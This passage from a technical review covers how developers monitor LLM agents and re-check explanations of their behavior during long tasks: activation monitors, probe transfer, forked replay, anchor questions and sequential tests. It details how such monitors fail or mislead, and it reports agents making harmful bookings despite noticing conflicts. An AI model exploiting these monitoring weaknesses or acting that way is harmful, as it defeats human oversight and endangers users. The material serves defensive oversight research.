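where hₜ is the activation at step t, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over successful runs, and d is the number of dimensions. The score of a run is its largest zₜ. This reached 0.787, while a comparison of the agent's text with text from successful runs reached only 0.551.

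A maximum over steps tends to rise as a run gets longer, so part of that 0.787 could reflect length. With the effect of transcript length removed, the monitor scored 0.679, so it does detect something besides length, but less than 0.787 suggests. Length alone is also an unreliable guide to failure, since failed runs had longer transcripts in the airline tasks but slightly shorter ones in the retail tasks.

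Task difficulty can also mislead, because a probe that appears to predict failure may only detect that a task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison that reads probes after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, compares them with a length-only baseline, and ranks each run only against other runs of the same task.

Simple rules do even better against a monitor when the goal is to identify the step where a run went wrong. In three sets of runs where agents mostly gave up, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, compared with 12% to 53% for the monitor. The rule did well because the researchers marked the point where the agent gave up as the failure step whenever no single action had made the task impossible. When they replayed the failed runs, only 11% contained an action that ruled out success.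 When they scored only those failures, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

The reference from successful runs can also become outdated. When Naagarajan and Streif made the same agent's choices more random, the monitor's AUROC dropped from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new reference raised it to 0.814. These differences are small, but the researchers advise recalibrating for each deployment.

Most alarms are also false when failures are rare. A version that combined activations with other signals caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 runs fail, it flags 63 of them and 990 successful runs, so only about 6% of its alarms are real. The researchers recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

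### Moving tool-use probes to another benchmark

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained two probes to read an agent's state just before it acts. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. They trained both probes on a collection of agent records from NVIDIA, then applied them unchanged to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The table shows how often the probes' predictions matched the correct labels.

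| Probe | Model | Original data | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | GPT-OSS-20B | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| Tool needed | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| Risk of the call | GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% | 46.6% |
| Risk of the call | Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 43.7% |

The risk probe failed on the new benchmark, while the tool-need probe scored higher there than on the original data, but the mix of labels could explain that improvement. The error rates that Tatsat and Shater report for the agents imply that about 88% of steps in the new benchmark needed a tool, so a rule that always answered "tool needed" would have matched the probe on GPT-OSS-20B and beaten it on Gemma. On the original data, where about half of the steps needed a tool, the probe had clearly learned something. The results on the new benchmark don't show how much of that carried over.

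The risk probe's 90% accuracy on the original data was only slightly better than always answering "low", because 87% to 89% of tool calls there were low-risk. The meaning of "risk" also changed between the datasets. The researchers had assigned the original labels by keywords in the tools' names and had to fit the new benchmark's tools into the same scheme. In one stock-trading episode, the probe rated all five steps as high-risk, including two that only looked up information. It may have been reacting to the subject of trading rather than to what each step did.

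Tatsat and Shater conclude that thresholds need recalibration for a new set of tools. A new threshold may not be enough for the risk probe, because it isn't clear that the probe measures what the new labels describe.

### Which readings carry over

A probe's reading seems more likely to carry over to a new context when its target is defined the same way there. In the word-pair task, the correct answer was always whatever the prompt had paired with the noun, however much filler followed. "High risk" depended on a list of keywords. A stable definition isn't enough, though, because the probe may have learned something that only coincided with the target in training. This apparently happened with the factuality probe that reversed during a conversation.

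How long a monitor stays reliable also depends on how the operator uses its score. If a longer context raised every score by the same amount, the ranking of possible actions at one step would not change, but a fixed threshold could trigger an alarm at every step. A threshold will therefore probably fail earlier than a ranking. The word-pair probe had a further advantage because the model's answer in the same context served as a reference point for its reading.

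The rule for combining scores also has to suit long inputs. This explanation has the most direct evidence, because the Gemini study compared several rules on the same short and long inputs. The other explanations are less certain because they come from comparing studies that differ in their models, tasks and probes. For the booking agent, they suggest using a monitor that checks whether the next edit conflicts with a file rule the agent can still read, with a threshold set over complete episodes of similar length.

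## How to re-check an explanation as the task goes on

An explanation of an agent's behavior can go out of date during a long task, so developers need to retest it while the agent works. Nobody has published a complete procedure for this, and the one below is a proposal that has not been tested as a whole. It combines published methods (anchor sets, forked replay, conformal labels and sequential tests) with some new parts. The new parts are the form of the record, the list of events that call for a check, the pairing of tests with explanations, and the use of survival rates to schedule checks.

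### Record the explanation as a claim that can fail

In *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, Ferrario and Loi (2020) showed why explanations need a date. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have to change for a model to decide differently. For example, a bank's model might approve a loan if the applicant earned $5,000 more. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant gets a raise, the applicant can follow the advice and still be refused. Ferrario and Loi propose using a history of such explanations to address this.

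An explanation of an agent can go out of date without any retraining, so the record also has to include the context. For the booking agent, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Made at | Step 10, before any compaction |
| Context | The exact text the model received, and a copy of the files |
| Question | Why did the agent leave parser.py alone? |
| Explanation | The billing warning in the notes |
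| Prediction | The agent works around the parser in 90% of restarts with the warning and 20% without it |
| Refuted if | Removing every copy of the warning changes that rate by less than 35 points |

Developers should save the model's actual input because the log still shows text that compaction has removed from that input. The prediction also has to cover what the agent would do without the warning. Otherwise, the explanation would seem to hold for as long as the agent left the parser alone, even if it did so for another reason.

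### Events that call for a new check

| Event | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Compaction | The text behind the explanation may be gone |
| Memory read or write | An old note may give the agent a new reason |
| Change of role | A probe's score may mean something else |
| New evidence on the topic | The agent may have good reason to change course |
| Finished subgoal | The agent may carry on with the subgoal |
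| Another agent's record enters the context | The agent may continue the other agent's pattern |

The experiments in the earlier sections support every row except the one on memory. For memory, *DriftGuard* (2026) compares pairs of runs to see how a stored memory affects the agent. It checks whether the next action differs in its tool, its arguments, or the set or order of its calls. It also compares later results, because a different action may not affect security or task success.

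Developers don't need to re-check every explanation after each event. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, studied a customer-service agent whose standing instructions change with experience. They stored the instructions as a network of linked rules and, after each edit, checked only the rules near the edited one. This checking added overhead at first, but it kept the instructions shorter than a plain-text method did, and the savings made up for the overhead after about 1,200 agent turns. Developers could borrow the idea by recording which files, notes and rules each explanation depends on. If the billing warning changes, they would then re-check the explanation for leaving parser.py alone, but not the one for the new file's name. Such a record will miss some dependencies, so a few scheduled checks are still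 necessary.

An explanation is also worth re-checking when the behavior it predicts becomes less likely. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, maintained counterfactual explanations while simple classifiers kept learning from artificial data that gradually changed. They repaired an explanation as soon as the classifier's probability for the predicted outcome fell below 0.6, without waiting for the outcome to change. At the end, 95% to 100% of the repaired explanations were valid, compared with 29% to 100% of those they left alone, depending on the data and the classifier. By the same logic, if the booking agent's probability of working around the parser falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the explanation is worth checking even though the agent usually still does what it predicts. Compaction is abrupt, though, so there may be no such decline beforehand.

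Companies have monitored explanations of simpler models for years. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a service that ranks input features by their attribution scores and compares the ranking in deployment with the ranking from training. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) shows that a single update to a model can invalidate an attribution, and proposes detecting such changes so that users don't have to constantly recompute every attribution.

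If an attribution changes abruptly when no event has occurred, the problem may be in the attribution method. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures how much attributions change from one time step to the next, and treats abrupt changes without a matching change in the input as a sign of an unreliable method. For agents, such a change is only a hint of unreliability, because an ordinary-looking tool result can change what the agent does.

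### Match the test to the explanation

| Explanation | Test | Sign of a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Ask anchor questions on a side branch | The probe ranks known answers less well than before |
| Attribution | Remove the credited text and all its copies again | Removal changes the action much less than before |
| Stated rationale | Restart with the reason removed or made false | The agent acts the same either way |
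| Goal ascription | Restart where the goal and a rival explanation predict different actions | The agent does what the rival predicts |

Every test should compare the old explanation with a fresh one of the same kind, and compare any difference in how well they predict with the noise floor. The old explanation is no longer valid if it predicts worse by more than the noise. If the fresh one also predicts poorly, the agent has become harder to predict, or the method no longer works in this context.

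Developers can re-check a probe by asking the agent anchor questions, whose answers are already known, in a side branch. This is a copy of the agent's context that keeps the questions and answers out of the main run. A probe that still measures the same thing should rank right answers above wrong ones. Some of the questions must concern the subject of the task, since Gemma's factuality probe kept working on general facts after it had reversed on the topic of the conversation. For a probe that detects whether the agent regards a file as off limits, the anchors could be files that the user has clearly forbidden or clearly asked the agent to edit.

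Li (2026) developed anchors for a related problem in *Who Drifted*. Companies often have a language model score their product's answers, and when the scores fall, either the product or the scoring model may have changed. Li's method uses 200 items with fixed human scores as anchors and has the scoring model re-score one after every five ordinary items. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the scoring model can move their scores. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the scoring model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the product. With only 50 anchors, and one re-scored after every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

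Anchors are less conclusive for an agent. A probe's score on an anchor question can change because the score now means something different or because the agent has changed its view. Asking the agent doesn't settle which, since Gemma's answers changed along with the probe's scores. A failed anchor is therefore a reason to stop relying on the probe until a test of behavior shows what happened.

Recomputing an attribution gives a fresh explanation directly. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) compared old and fresh explanations for models that detect fraudulent transactions. Each explanation listed the five features that mattered most to a model's score. Ozechi tested it by replacing those features with typical values and measuring how much the score moved. Replacing the features listed in an old model's explanations moved a retrained model's scores 72% to 77% as much as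 replacing those listed in fresh explanations. Retained validity would require subtracting the effect of replacing five random features, which hardly changes these figures. The gap between old and fresh explanations also didn't grow over four successive periods.

A feature ranking can stay stable while the top features lose influence on a model's scores. For the model that Ozechi never retrained, the rankings stayed similar from one period to the next (correlations of 0.81 to 0.83), but replacing the top five features moved the scores 9% less in the last period than in the first. So developers should re-test an attribution by removing text, rather than by checking whether the list of important passages looks the same.

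**Rationales and goals.** Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who says an agent acted because of something in its history should restart the agent with that part changed. They distinguish four kinds of change: repairing an error, attributing the same words to another source, substituting neutral or idealized history of the same length, and inserting an error or a summary. In one experiment they cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words came from the model's own thoughts. If the booking agent's rationale is that it obeys the notes file, its developers could move the warning into a tool result and see whether the agent still complies.

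Asking the agent can't replace a restart. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in which an action is harmful only because of facts on two separate pages. For example, one page describes a spa session in a 40 °C tub, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In 81% to 87% of the runs where a DeepSeek model made a harmful booking, the model had already noted the conflict in its reasoning. In those runs, a check that only asked whether the model saw the problem would have wrongly predicted that it would not make the booking.

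*ReplayRCA* (2026) measures the noise floor with a placebo, which restarts the run at the same step with the agent's original action and the same restoring procedure used for a changed action. The differences among these restarts therefore include any disturbance that restoring causes. Single runs can vary a lot between repeats even when the overall rate is stable. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at high reasoning effort, the share of harmful actions changed only from 51.7% to 49.7%, but 19% of the tasks ended differently.

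### Check that a restored run matches the original

Restarting a run from a saved point may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random, with a fixed script choosing the actions in place of a model. They saved the environment at 24 points and started five copies from each save with the same random seed, the number that determines a sequence of random draws. The copies from each save always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the save didn't record how far the original run had progressed through its random sequence. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

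Agreement among restored copies of a run is not evidence that they match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend reporting a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the live one when nobody has edited the history. They found no such measurement in earlier work, including Min and colleagues' matched comparison of summaries with fuller histories. It may be impossible to repeat a run exactly with a hosted model, in which case developers would have to show that restored and live runs produce similar distributions of outcomes, within a margin they set beforehand.

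The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, which did not involve a model. Whether they would change a real agent's behavior is still unknown.

### Train a fresh probe for each step

Forked replay can also supply labels for new probes. In April 2026, *From Actions to Understanding* used it to train probes that predict whether the agent is on course to succeed, with separate probes for each step of a task. The agent was Llama 2 7B, a small, old model fine-tuned for science experiments and household tasks in text games.

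At each step, the researchers let the agent finish the task several times from that point and averaged the rewards, which gave a step reward r between 0 and 1. They then compared r with rewards from successful and failing calibration steps, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The comparison with successful steps is

p_s = (successful calibration steps with a reward of r or less + 1) / (all successful calibration steps + 1)

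The comparison with failing steps, p_f, works the same way but counts rewards of r or more. A step counts as failing if p_s is below 0.1 and p_f is at least 0.1, and as successful if p_f is below 0.1 and p_s is at least 0.1. Otherwise it gets no label.

In an invented example, calibration uses 19 successful and 19 failing steps, and the new step has a reward of 0.2. No successful calibration step had a reward that low, so p_s = 1/20 = 0.05. Eight failing ones had a reward of at least 0.2, so p_f = 9/20 = 0.45, and the new step counts as failing.

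If new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps, the method mislabels at most 10% of successful steps and at most 10% of failing steps. The share of "failing" labels that are wrong can still be much higher than 10%. For example, among 900 successful steps and 100 failing ones, the method could label 90 of the successful steps as failing, and nearly half of all "failing" labels could then be wrong.

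The probes agreed with the labels 83% to 100% of the time at steps 2 to 10 on the kinds of science tasks the agent had trained on, and 60% to 95% of the time on household tasks. Many of the science scores are 91% or 92%, which suggests that each is based on only about a dozen labeled steps.

Each step has its own probes, so the results show that a fresh reading is possible at every step, but not how long an earlier reading stays valid. Applying the probe from step 3 at steps 4 to 10 would be a simple test of this. The guarantee on the labels also may not hold after compaction, since the new steps might no longer resemble the calibration steps.

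### How long to wait between checks

Let λ be the probability that an explanation lapses at a quiet step, meaning one without any of the listed events, and q the probability that it lapses at a particular event. The probability that it is still valid after k quiet steps and some events is

survival = (1 − λ)^k × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Nobody has measured λ for explanations of agents, so the following figures use 0.01 as an illustration. For compaction, 1 − q can be 0.37, the share of restarts in which Woolford and Suzuki's coding agent kept its decision under the default method. One such compaction does as much damage as

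ln 0.37 / ln 0.99 ≈ 99 quiet steps.

| Since the last check | Probability that the explanation is still valid |
|---|---|
| 10 quiet steps | 0.90 |
| 50 quiet steps | 0.61 |
| 99 quiet steps | 0.37 |
| 1 compaction | 0.37 |
| 50 quiet steps and 1 compaction | 0.22 |
| 2 compactions | 0.14 |

To keep the risk of a lapse between checks at or below 10%, a developer needs 0.99^k ≥ 0.9, where k is the number of quiet steps between checks. This gives k ≤ 10.5, so the developer would check about every ten quiet steps and immediately after each compaction.

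An assumed rate of 0.01 may be too pessimistic. In each of Woolford and Suzuki's 15 runs without compaction, the agent kept its decision through at least 71 more model calls, or at least 1,065 in total. If λ is constant and each call counts as a step, λ would be below about 0.003 for that decision. A compaction would then count as much as at least 350 quiet steps, and scheduled checks would matter much less than checks after events.

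Developers can estimate λ for their own agent by dividing the number of lapses by the quiet steps they watched while the explanation was still valid. The total includes steps from episodes that ended without a lapse, which statisticians call censored because they show only that the explanation lasted at least that long. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this approach to 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models, recording the turn at which each model first answered wrongly under pressure.

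The assumption that λ is constant is probably wrong. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which they could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward in about one-sixth of the 84,540 runs. For some models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, the risk of giving in was concentrated in an early spike. For others it was flat or had two peaks. The agents' stated reasons also varied with timing, as 43% of those that gave in during the first steps wrote about impulse or craving, compared with 16% of those that gave in during the last steps. Checks scheduled using an average λ would be too rare during a spike and too frequent afterwards.

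### Why checks within one episode count for less

Suppose a developer checks an explanation at 60 quiet steps and it passes every time. If the checks are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the lapse rate is below about 5%. This is the same calculation that gave 59 safe episodes for setting an alarm threshold.

Sixty checks in one episode don't show how often an explanation fails across episodes, because they share most of their context. An explanation might fail from the start in the one episode out of ten where the user writes in another language, and never fail in the rest. A developer who checked one ordinary episode 60 times would see 60 passes and learn nothing about the episodes where the explanation fails.

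Under a standard correction for correlated results, n checks in an episode give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent checks, where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two checks. With ρ = 0.5, 60 checks are equivalent to about two independent ones, and two passes rule out only lapse rates above 78%. Running a few checks in each of many episodes is therefore better than running many checks in one.

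### Checking repeatedly without piling up false alarms

A developer who looks at the results after every check and stops as soon as they look bad will raise many false alarms. Li tried a common industry practice, repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after each new observation, and got a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Some tests stay valid no matter how often you check the results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds them from e-processes. An e-process is a running score whose expected value, while nothing has changed, is at most 1 whenever you stop. If nothing has changed, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole task to at most 5%.

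For example, suppose a probe normally gets 95% of anchor questions right and would get 70% right after a lapse. The score starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74, and each wrong one by 0.30/0.05 = 6. While the probe still works, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 6 ≈ 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If the first two answers are wrong, the score reaches 36 and sets off the alarm.

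This simple version reacts slowly if the lapse comes late. After 20 right answers, the score has fallen to about 0.002, and it would take six wrong answers in a row to raise it to 20. Li's method reduces this problem by adjusting the multipliers based on the results so far. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, it raised false alarms in about 3% of runs.

The guarantee is suitable for a single episode because it doesn't require independent answers. However, a working probe must have a 95% chance of getting the next question right, whatever has happened so far. Repeating the same question would violate this condition, because a probe that got it wrong once will probably do so again. Li therefore draws each anchor at random from a larger set.

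*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers may have to suspend old calibration guarantees after a detected break and rebuild them under the new conditions. For an agent, this means making a new explanation after an alarm and starting its record from the current step, not just lowering the threshold and carrying on.

### Asking may change the agent

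Zhou and colleagues measured how much asking an agent a question can change what it does next. They restored DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's runs at the page where the next click confirms the booking. In one branch the agent continued directly, and in the other the researchers first asked it whether it should submit or stop. The question lowered the rate of harmful bookings from 91.8% to 86.4% without reasoning, and from 75.9% to 64.4% at high reasoning effort.

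Asking questions on a side branch keeps them from affecting the main run, but they still slightly change the agent on that branch. Developers should therefore ask questions on one branch and observe behavior on another where nobody has asked any.

Some monitoring tools change the main run on purpose. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares each user message with a small set of anchor texts and inserts a drift score into the agent's context. This might help the agent correct itself, but every later explanation of its behavior has to include the effect of the inserted scores.

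### Cost and closed models

Suppose a full check uses 20 restarts with the billing warning and 20 without it, each lasting five steps. The check then takes 200 steps, as many as the booking task itself. Running it every ten steps would take 4,000 steps, compared with 600 if it were run after each of three events.

It therefore makes sense to ask anchor questions, which take little compute, on a schedule and to reserve forked replays for events and alarms. Saving the agent's state takes little time or storage by comparison. In *RippleCP* (2026), a checkpoint of a coding agent took 4.4 seconds to save and 9.7 seconds to restore on average, and filled about 14 megabytes. But those checkpoints leave out running processes, where Pakhomov and Nijkamp's unsaved random sequence was stored.

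Closed models don't expose their activations, so developers can't use probes on them. They can still compare the agent's actions in forked replays and its answers to anchor questions. Nautilus Compass also works without access to activations. Its developers, who present it as a product, report raising its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.92, mostly by choosing better anchor texts. It scores only what the user writes, so it would miss a lapse caused by compaction.

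With a closed model, answers to the anchor questions may also change because the provider has replaced the model without notice. Asking the same questions in an empty context helps identify the cause. If the answers change there too, the model has probably changed. If they change only in the agent's long context, the context is the more likely cause.

### When a re-check shares the first reading's flaw

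A re-check can repeat the mistake it is supposed to find. If a probe detects the answer that the context calls for instead of the true one, a new probe trained on the same kind of data will probably do the same. The old and new readings will then agree, and retained validity will be close to 1 even though both are wrong.

How much a passed check is worth depends on how often it would miss a lapse. If S is the probability of survival before the check, m is the probability that a lapsed explanation passes, and valid explanations always pass, then

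P(valid after a pass) = S / (S + (1 − S)m)

After one compaction, the probability S that the explanation is still valid is 0.37. If a check misses 20% of lapses, passing it raises that probability to about 0.75. Passing a second, independent check with the same miss rate raises it to 0.94. But if the second check misses the same lapses as the first, the probability stays at 0.75 however often the developer repeats it. The second check should therefore be of a different kind, such as a forked replay after a probe reading. The developer should measure how closely the restored state used for the replay matches the original run.
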